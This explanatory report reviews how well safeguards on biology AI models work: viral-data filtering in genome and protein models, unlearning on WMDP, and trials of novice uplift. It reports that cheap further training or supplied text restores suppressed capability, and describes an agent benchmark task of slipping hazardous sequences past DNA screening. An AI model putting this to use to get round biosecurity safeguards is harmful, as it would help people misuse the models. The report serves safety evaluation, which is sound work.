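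Developers often release the weights of these models, so anyone could strip out refusals or screening software, and data filtering is therefore the usual safeguard. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Evo team as wanting to keep an openly shared model from spreading the ability to design viruses that cause disease in people. For ESM3-open, EvolutionaryScale removed viral data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The company also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

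Excluding viral data also removes knowledge that helps people design vaccines. Some developers have kept viral data. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model built for studying viruses, judges the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the model's training data infect humans.

### Two measures in place of accuracy

These models don't answer questions, so evaluators need other scores. One is prediction error on held-out sequences. For a protein $x$ with $L$ amino acids, the evaluator hides one amino acid at a time and records the probability that the model gives to the correct one:

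$$\text{error} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid \text{the rest of the protein})$$

The error is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave all 20 standard amino acids equal probability would have an error of $\log 20$, or about 3.0. Evaluators often report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the power of the error. It is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between, so equal probabilities give a perplexity of 20 for proteins and 4 for DNA.

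The other score uses laboratory measurements of mutations. In a deep mutational scan, researchers make many variants of one protein, often thousands, and measure how well each works. ESM-2 can score a mutation by comparing the probabilities of the new and original amino acids at that position:

$$s = \log p(\text{new}) - \log p(\text{original})$$

The evaluator ranks the variants by $s$ and by the laboratory result, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks:

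$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_{\text{model}}, R_{\text{lab}})}{\sigma_{R_{\text{model}}}\,\sigma_{R_{\text{lab}}}}$$

The model was not trained on the laboratory results. It can do well because evolution tends to remove damaging mutations, which makes them rare in its training sequences.

### Why Evo 2's low scores are hard to interpret

Brixi and colleagues confirmed that Evo 2 had high perplexity on eukaryotic viruses. They also found no correlation between its scores and laboratory results for proteins from viruses that infect humans, although it did well on bacterial and human proteins. They consider this consistent with the exclusion working as intended. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governance, states as fact that removing the sequences weakened the model.

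Black and colleagues measured the model's median perplexity as 3.84 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans, barely better than the 4 it would get by giving all four DNA bases equal probability. They had shortened the stretch of DNA the model could process at once, which may have made the result slightly worse.

A filtered model's low score on viruses doesn't show how much the filtering lowered it. Viruses seem to be hard even for models that trained on some of them. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM3-open's internal representations separate viral proteins from cellular ones, and so do those of related models whose training data included a very small number of viruses. An unfiltered Evo 2 would also have trained mostly on non-viral DNA, so it might have been weak on viruses too.

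The evidence for ESM3-open is better. Its developers compared mutation prediction on viral and non-viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues summarize the result as a substantial loss on viral proteins and little loss elsewhere. General damage to the model is an unlikely cause of the viral loss, because the loss on non-viral proteins was small. The keyword filter is also an unlikely cause, since scoring a mutation doesn't require a description of the protein's function. The comparison doesn't establish how easily further training could undo the exclusion.

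### Protein models with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues built the comparison that Evo 2 lacks, using the design of ESM-2. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, both on about 49.5 million proteins and on filtered versions of the same collection. Each filter removes everything the narrower ones do:

| Filter | What it removes | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
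| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses and non-viral proteins that resemble theirs | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Tier 1 is close to ESM3-open's data exclusion, and tier 2 is close to Evo 2's. At the largest model size, 3 billion parameters, the team had the resources for only tiers 0 and 1.

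The filtered models trained on the remaining proteins slightly more often, but less than 1% of the data was removed in tiers 1 to 3, so this almost certainly made little difference.

To measure prediction error, Maiwald and colleagues held out 5,161 viral proteins, in five non-overlapping groups, and 3,000 non-viral proteins as a control. For mutation effects, they used ProteinGym, a public collection of deep mutational scans with 31 viral and 186 non-viral data sets. They also removed proteins at least 80% identical to a test protein from the training data, including the unfiltered version, so that the baseline couldn't do well just by memorizing near-copies of the test proteins.

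The table shows the effect of the tier 1 filter on viral proteins:

| Parameters | Rise in prediction error (nats) | Change in mutation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 nats means perplexity was about 19% higher. Of the changes in mutation correlation, only the last two are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.0003, which don't account for chance variation in training.

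On non-viral proteins, the mutation correlation changed by less than 0.009 at every model size. Prediction error stayed within 0.008 nats of the baseline, and an equivalence test ruled out a change larger than 0.02. The 0.02 margin is small compared with the viral effect in the largest model, but it exceeds the viral effect in the two smallest models, so the test can't show that the filter was selective in those two.

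A third test measured how well the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. In the largest model, filtering lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it on non-viral proteins by 0.6.

Tier 0 also removes the non-viral relatives. At 3 billion parameters, it raised error by about 0.26 nats, compared with 0.173 nats for tier 1. The tier 1 model had evidently learned something about viral proteins from similar proteins in other organisms. The extra filtering made almost no difference in the smallest models.

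### How much comes from retroviruses

The average change of −0.124 describes few virus families well. Retroviruses supplied six of the 31 data sets, and their mutation correlation fell by 0.342 on average. Those six account for about 53% of the total loss, and without them the average drop would be about 0.07. The correlation for the flavivirus family, which includes dengue, fell by 0.294, but that figure comes from only three data sets, and its 95% interval just includes zero. For influenza's family, which had nine data sets, the drop was 0.018. Maiwald and colleagues say they can be confident of a loss only for retroviruses.

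Retroviruses account for an even larger share of the rise in prediction error, 77.5%, partly because of how the researchers assembled the test. They drew similar numbers of proteins from the three largest groups, although the groups differ greatly in size. As a result, retroviruses make up 18% of the viral test proteins but only 3% of the viral proteins that the filter removed. The reported figures imply that prediction error rose by about 0.75 nats for a typical retroviral protein and 0.05 for the others. If retroviruses had made up 3% of the test too, the average rise would have been about 0.07 nats instead of 0.17.

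This matters because governments worry most about viruses in other groups. At 650 million parameters, the error rose by 0.361 nats on viruses that infect humans but are not on biosecurity control lists, a group made up mostly of retroviruses. It rose by 0.070 on listed pathogens other than influenza A, and 0.008 on influenza A.

Filtering may have had little effect on influenza because even the "unfiltered" baseline model had seen few influenza proteins. The training collection keeps one representative from each cluster of similar proteins, and influenza strains are very alike. Maiwald and colleagues then removed close matches to their test proteins and to 917 other influenza A proteins. A developer who trained on every available strain could find a larger effect.

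### What recovery cost

Maiwald and colleagues count a capability as recovered when the filtered model, after further training, matches the original score of the unfiltered model of the same size. The 3-billion-parameter model took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor to reach that score for prediction error, which would cost about $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The range is wide because they tested this model at only four points during the retraining. Mutation prediction recovered sooner, at a cost of roughly $16 to $24.

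Smaller models were cheaper to restore. At 650 million parameters, recovering prediction error on the most expensive group of viruses took about $15 of computing, and the two smallest models recovered for a few cents. The cost rises with size partly because larger models process each protein more slowly. They also have a wider gap to close, and their faster learning doesn't make up for it.

These figures leave out the cost of finding suitable data. That is reasonable for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are public, but it makes comparisons with language models awkward. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model would take only about $50 of computing for someone who already had the right documents, even though the filter res
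isted ten times as much retraining as other safeguards.

Recovery was incomplete on some data sets. On a second collection of 45 viral data sets, each retrained model scored more than 0.05 below the baseline on at most two, and the largest shortfall was 0.136. At 650 million parameters, retraining also slightly raised the error on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which was more than filtering had raised it.

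The comparison is uneven because the unfiltered models got no extra training on viruses. In some tests the retrained models beat the baseline, by 1.87 percentage points in contact prediction at 650 million parameters. In a later, fairer experiment, the researchers gave three of the largest models (unfiltered, filtered, and filtered then retrained) the same further training on laboratory measurements. On held-out viral data sets, the retrained model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered one, while the filtered model was 0.063 behind.

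The same experiment shows how much the choice of baseline can change a recovery figure. When the further training included no viral measurements, the filtered model's viral correlation still rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before further training. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two models shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091, or by 22%.

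### BioRiskEval

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the smaller version of Evo 2, which has 7 billion parameters. Their framework, BioRiskEval, has three kinds of test:

| Test | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence prediction | 10.2 million viral sequences from human hosts | Perplexity |
| Mutation effects | 156,178 variants from 16 deep mutational scans | Rank correlation, ignoring its sign |
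| Virulence | 369 influenza A records with lethal doses measured in mice | Ordinary correlation |

Further training quickly restored sequence prediction for a virus species left out of the retraining data, if the data covered related species. Perplexity on the species fell to the level of harmless bacterial DNA after 0.72 H100 hours of computing, which cost about $3 at Maiwald and colleagues' price. When the data left out a whole genus, the next larger grouping, perplexity fell by about 20% in one case, staying above that of the harmless DNA, and didn't fall significantly in the other.

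On the mutation test, the average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 H100 hours, which would cost about $116. Wei and colleagues ignore the correlation's sign, so a model that ranked variants backwards would get credit, and even random scores would average about 0.015 on these 16 data sets. The starting value was therefore close to chance. The final value was close to that of ESM-2, whose developers didn't remove viruses from its training data, but Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest and don't think it shows a real-world threat.

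Mutation prediction also improved without any change to the model's weights. Wei and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a measurement from one layer's activations. They fitted it on 3.6% of the mutation data and tested it on most of the rest. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159, again close to ESM-2's. A virulence probe, fitted on 37 influenza records and tested on 332, reached 0.46.

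Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter, but their own control makes this less clear. They fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher for mutations and 77% higher for virulence, which puts Llama's scores at about 0.10 and 0.26. A good part of each Evo 2 score therefore came from patterns in the test data that a probe can pick up without any knowledge of genomes. For instance, the mutations used for fitting and testing came from the same proteins, so the probe could learn something about each protein from the measurements themselves.

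Evo 2's advantage over Llama suggests that its activations contain useful biological information. The model could have learned this from the animals, bacteria and bacteria-infecting viruses in its training data. Maiwald and colleagues found the same kind of transfer when filtered models improved on viral proteins without seeing any viral measurements. The probe results can therefore be explained without assuming that viral sequences slipped past the filter.

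The comparison with ESM-2 is also uneven. Evo 2's probe was fitted using thousands of laboratory measurements, while ESM-2 ranked the variants without any. If Wei and colleagues had fitted a probe to ESM-2 as well, its score would probably have risen above Evo 2's.

Finally, a filter, or an attempt to undo one, can change one of the three scores a lot and another hardly at all. For example, further training on influenza sharply lowered Evo 2's perplexity on influenza sequences but improved the best virulence score by only about 5%.

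### What each baseline allows

Black and colleagues used a different control, a copy of Evo 2 further trained on viruses that infect bacteria. They compared it with a copy further trained on viruses that infect humans. On 12 genomes absent from both copies' training data, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.73 in the control and to 3.55 in the copy trained on human viruses. The harmless training thus produced about a third as much improvement, and the difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. At identifying coronavirus mutations that help the virus evade antibodies, the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, the control did no better than chance (0.5), and a specialized tool scored 0.8.

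All three teams found that a modest amount of further training restores at least some of the missing performance. They also found signs that knowledge of one kind of virus transfers poorly to distant kinds. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter models, the narrower filters mostly reduced performance on the virus families they removed, not on other viruses. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' difficulty transferring from one genus to another.

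Only Maiwald and colleagues can say what fraction of the lost capability returned, because the others didn't measure how much there was to lose. Black and colleagues' control separates the effect of training on human viruses from the effect of extra training in general. Wei and colleagues use ESM-2 as a reference point, which is useful, but it can't replace an unfiltered Evo 2 because it is a protein model with different training data and a different way of scoring mutations.

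If an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.164 on the mutation test, the retraining restored everything the filter had removed. If it would have scored 0.40, the retraining closed only 36% of the gap. Training two small genome models, one with eukaryotic viruses in its training data and one without, would help narrow down how much the filter removed, although Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that models that are too small might show no effect on mutation prediction.

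## What a lower score says about biological risk

Developers want a lower score on a test like WMDP because they hope it makes a biological attack less likely. That hope depends on three inferences:

1. A model that scores lower knows less about biological weapons.
2. A model that knows less gives less useful help.
3. People who get less useful help are less likely to do harm.

A lower score may correctly indicate that a model has lost hazardous knowledge, but the model may still be able to explain a paper that a user gives it. Even if the model's help does get worse, the risk may not fall, because the user might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

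### From public questions to more dangerous knowledge

WMDP contains only questions that experts judged safe to publish, so an intervention could lower the score and leave the more dangerous knowledge intact. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing Zephyr-7B, before and after RMU, on both the public biology questions and 122 others they had withheld as too sensitive. The public score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and they report that accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to the public score both before and after. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

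With only 122 questions, the same 32.5-point drop would have a 95% interval of about 21 to 44 points. RMU clearly lowered the score on the more dangerous questions too, but the true drop on them could be a third smaller than on the public ones.

The check covers one model, Zephyr, and one method, RMU. RMU lowered Zephyr's score on ordinary textbook virology to about chance, so it would probably have lowered the score on almost any questions about dangerous viruses. A more selective method might remove the facts in the public questions and leave those in the withheld questions.

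The public and withheld questions also have a common origin, since experts wrote them all for the public test and the team then took some out. Any topic that nobody wrote about is therefore missing from both sets. Li and colleagues' threat model covers an attack from the first idea through designing, building and testing a pathogen to releasing it, but they deliberately limited their questions about release.

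Li and colleagues cite this check as evidence that models with lower WMDP scores are "less capable for malicious use". But the check compared one multiple-choice test with another, so it can't show whether an attacker would get less help. In their summary for the Center for AI Safety, they also say unlearning removes the model's knowledge of the withheld questions, though that knowledge may only be blocked.

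### When the answer is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model without hazardous knowledge could still use it when someone supplied it. They took 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had to meet three conditions:

1. It has a single correct answer, which an expert would know without seeing the abstract.
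2. A nonexpert would find it hard without the abstract.
3. A nonexpert would find it trivial with the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues tested each model "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. Like the baseline, the filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had kept facts out of the models without affecting their ability to read about those facts. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even with the answer in the prompt. None of the safeguards worked when the researchers trained the models further on hazardous text and then supplied the abstract.

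Many chatbots and agents can now search the web, and a search can put a passage missing from the training data into the prompt. Suppose a baseline scores 70% without search and 85% with it, while a filtered model scores 45% and 82%. The measured suppression is 25 points without search and 3 points with it. An evaluator who reports only the 25-point figure overstates how much the safeguard limits users who have a search tool.

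The open-book test probably makes this problem look worse than it is, because the models didn't have to find the abstract. A model that searches for itself has to choose search terms, recognize which papers matter and deal with sources that disagree or leave things out. A filtered model may be worse at all of this, since it has seen less of the field's vocabulary. A more realistic test would have the baseline and the filtered model find their own sources with the same search tool.

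O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person could use the search tool directly, so a model that only passes on search results adds little. This argument is strongest for questions like those in their test, which a nonexpert with the abstract would find trivial. It is weaker when the user needs someone to explain a difficult paper, combine several papers or work out why an experiment failed. A model with search could help with these tasks much more than a search engine could, partly by using general scientific ability, which developers try to preserve when they filter.

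A company that runs a model on its own computers can benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users. A circuit-broken model would be much less useful for this because it has trouble with the text even when the company supplies it.

### Tasks with several steps

Someone trying to make a weapon would need to complete a series of tasks, each of which might require several facts. The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tests parts of such a workflow. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on two ABC-Bench tasks for 13 open-weight models, including Beam.

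In the fragment design task, an agent divides a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a laboratory could order and join together. In the screening task, it tries to get hazardous sequences past the software that checks DNA orders. Each task uses ten sequences, and every model tried each sequence three times. The agents worked entirely on computers, and nobody ordered any DNA.

Reflection also gave the models four tests of biological knowledge. Beam's results were:

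| Test | Beam's score | Rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 52% | Joint 3 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 8 |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 8 |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 82.1% | 11 |
| ABC-Bench, screening | 27.9% | 11 |

Beam scored highest on the test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens but ranked near the bottom on both practical tasks. The rankings are imprecise because the top five models on the pathogen test were within a point of each other and the practical tasks used only ten sequences each. Still, a model's score on a knowledge test seems to be a poor guide to how well it can carry out a task. The drop in that score after suppression may be a poor guide too, so a large drop on WMDP could come with a small or large drop on tasks like these.

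If a job has $k$ steps and the model completes each with probability $p$, independently and with no second chances, it finishes the job with probability

$$P = p^k$$

If a job has ten independent steps that must all succeed, an intervention that lowers the success rate on each step from 90% to 80% lowers the success rate on the whole job from 35% to 11%. A modest drop on single questions could therefore understate the loss of practical capability.

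Repeated attempts can reduce the effect of an intervention. If an intervention lowers the success rate on a task from 80% to 50%, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts falls only from 99% to 88%. Beam averaged 27.9% on the screening task, but 51.6% when Reflection counted only the best of the three attempts on each sequence. In fragment design, Beam solved all ten sequences at least once. An attacker who can tell a good answer from a bad one gets closer to the best score than to the average, so evaluators should compare the baseline and the modified model on both.

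Multi-step tests have floors and ceilings too. Eleven of the 13 models solved every fragment design sequence within three attempts, so that measure could not show a small loss in any of them. Reflection also cautions that passing its checks doesn't show that a DNA company would accept an order or that the pieces would join correctly in a laboratory. Three language models graded the screening task, which adds another source of error.

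Reflection didn't test a suppressed model alongside its own baseline. ABC-Bench could be used for that comparison without any changes, although a test with ten sequences would detect only a large effect.

### What happened in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI help changes what people can do in a laboratory is a randomized trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks with either language models or the internet alone. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with the internet alone.

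With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The difference of −1.4 points has a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +6, so the language models might have nearly doubled the success rate or lowered it substantially. The models were also from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable.

Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI, rather than a modified model with its baseline, but their result still puts a rough limit on what suppression could have achieved. If a suppressed model is at least as useful as no model, suppression can lower people's success rate by no more than the baseline model raises it. The trial's best estimate is that the models didn't raise it at all, though the interval includes a rise of up to about 6 points. The limit applies only to novices using those models, and it could fail if a suppressed model misled users with confident wrong answers.

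No published trial appears to have compared people using a suppressed model with people using its baseline. Such a trial would need a lot of people because so few novices succeed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the number needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2 \, \left[p_B(1-p_B) + p_M(1-p_M)\right]}{(p_B - p_M)^2}$$

Here $p_B$ is the success rate with the baseline and $p_M$ the rate with the modified model.

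| Success with baseline | Success with modified model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 745 |
| 6% | 0% | 123 |
| 20% | 10% | 196 |
| 50% | 25% | 55 |

Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to reliably detect even a drop in the success rate from 6% to zero. Detecting a drop from 6% to 3% would take nearly ten times as many people in each group.

Researchers could instead measure an intermediate step that about half of the participants complete. Groups the size of Hong and colleagues' would then be large enough to detect a halving of the completion rate. But success at one step doesn't mean someone could finish the whole process, and an intervention might make an early step harder without affecting the step where most people fail. A laboratory trial also has to use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, so even a very large trial would measure risk indirectly.

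### Comparison with rival models

Before releasing a model, some companies compare it with models that people can already use. This measures not suppression but how much the release would add to existing capability:

$$\text{added capability} = S_{\text{released}} - S_{\text{best rival}}$$

Suppose the best rival scores 75% on a hazardous-knowledge test. One company filters its training data, and its model scores 60% instead of the 85% it would have scored without filtering. Another company releases a weaker model that scores 60% with no intervention. Both models score 15 points below the rival, but only the first company suppressed its model's score, by 25 points.

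In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Code World Model scored 78.1% on WMDP biology, while three other open models scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. The gap is too large to be due to sampling error alone, but it is not evidence that anyone removed hazardous knowledge, because a lower score than another model's may reveal little about its cause.

OpenAI made a more demanding comparison in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Its researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology, imitating what an attacker might do after the release. They compared this version with o3, an OpenAI model whose weights weren't public, and with other open-weight models. The further-trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, and the researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models without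 substantially advancing them. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data, but the study didn't include an unfiltered gpt-oss, so it can't show how much the filter helped.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, by 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said exactly what they removed or how they judged whether it worked. If a company reports only how its model compares with rivals' models, outsiders can't tell whether the filter was worth having.

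#### The Beam trial

Reflection compared Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3, in a small trial. An outside company recruited 20 people who had no science or engineering education and had not studied beyond the undergraduate level. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with help only from the assigned model. An expert graded the plans on 14 weighted points, and nobody did any laboratory work.

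The results were:

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. The other nine averaged about 1.1. Reflection says the difference is not statistically significant but still describes it as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam. That is too generous, since the advantage depends almost entirely on one person.

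Reflection also concludes that neither model gives novices material help toward a biological weapon. The trial can't establish this because it had no group working without AI and was too small to rule out rare successes. One of ten Beam users scored above zero, which is compatible with a true rate from less than 1% to about 45%.

The trial's design is in one respect closer than Hong and colleagues' to what an evaluator of suppression needs, because both groups used a language model. Replacing Kimi K3 with an unsuppressed version of Beam would make the trial a test of suppression. But Beam and Kimi K3 differ in many ways, including how often they refuse. On BioTIER, the refusal test described earlier, Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Even if Beam's lower score in the trial reflected a real difference, refusals could explain it.

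Lost knowledge is a less likely explanation. Beam and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on the two tests closest to the trial's subject, with 61% and 60% on human pathogens and 52% and 50.5% on virology. Reflection mentions filtering harmful content from Beam's training data, but the examples it gives are sexual content and personal information. It plans to add filters for specific harms.

#### What rivals mean for suppression

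Rival models matter even when an evaluator has measured suppression correctly, because an attacker can choose which model to use. Let $f$ be the share of would-be attackers who would use the modified model, with everyone else using an equally capable model that nobody has suppressed. The average success rate then falls by

$$\Delta = f \, (p_B - p_M)$$

If suppression lowers the success rate from 6% to 3% and a fifth of attackers use the modified model, the average success rate across all attackers falls by only 0.6 percentage points. The intervention worked as well as its developer claimed, but most attackers chose another model. Suppression reduces risk more when the model is clearly stronger than anything else available or when other developers suppress their models as well.

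When each release is compared only with its rivals, small increases can add up unnoticed. If every company may release a model that scores two points above the best existing one, because two points seems immaterial, the best available score could rise by 20 points in ten releases, even though each company could truthfully say it had added almost nothing. Comparing every release with the same fixed reference, such as people working without AI or the models available on a certain date, would reveal the total increase.

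### The case for proxy tests and the case against

Multiple-choice questions are still useful to evaluators, even though they are far from real attacks. Li and colleagues developed WMDP partly because the alternatives at the time were private, laborious and specific to a few routes to a weapon. A model could do badly on those routes and still be dangerous in other ways, and outside researchers couldn't use private tests to develop better interventions.

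A public proxy test avoids some of these problems. Anyone can repeat it, and the baseline and the modified model can answer the same questions. WMDP was expensive to write but is cheap to run. With its 1,273 biology questions, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 6 points, even without a paired analysis. A laboratory trial with a success rate near 50% would need more than a thousand people in each group for the same precision. A developer who wants to compare 20 versions of a filter can't run 20 such trials.

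Critics object that knowledge isn't what stops most people from making a biological weapon, because they would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Li and colleagues reply that automated and outsourced laboratory work may remove some of these obstacles, and that certain kinds of knowledge can help a person get around them. They add that knowing about more dangerous threats can increase the expected harm even if the obstacles remain.

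These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't establish how much risk falls when a score falls. Hong and colleagues' result fits the critics' view, since novices with language models did no better than those with the internet alone. It also fits Li and colleagues' view, because the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, and laboratory automation may improve.

More practically, a proxy test can stop tracking what it stands for. Once the questions are public, they can end up in training data, and developers can choose methods that do well on them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP doesn't test skills such as interpreting images or using tools, which real misuse might require. Some open models also score above 85% on its biology questions, close to the ceiling.

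The need to avoid publishing dangerous information still partly limits more realistic tests. The specialists who wrote the grading points for the Beam trial left out several key ones because a complete list could have been hazardous. A participant could score well with a plan that lacked something essential, so even this score was only a proxy for whether the plan would work.

Developers can use simple tests to choose among versions of an intervention and save more demanding tests for the final comparison. They could run public questions on every version, then test the best one and its baseline on withheld questions and multi-step tasks, and with access to a search tool. A trial with human participants makes sense only if the baseline helps people enough that a reduction in that help could be measured.

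If a modified model scores 30 points below the baseline on closed-book questions but matches it when both can search, the developer has shown that the modified model has less knowledge, but not that its users get less help. The case for lower risk is much stronger if the drop persists on multi-step tasks with search, although how much lower the risk is still depends on who uses the model and what other resources they have.
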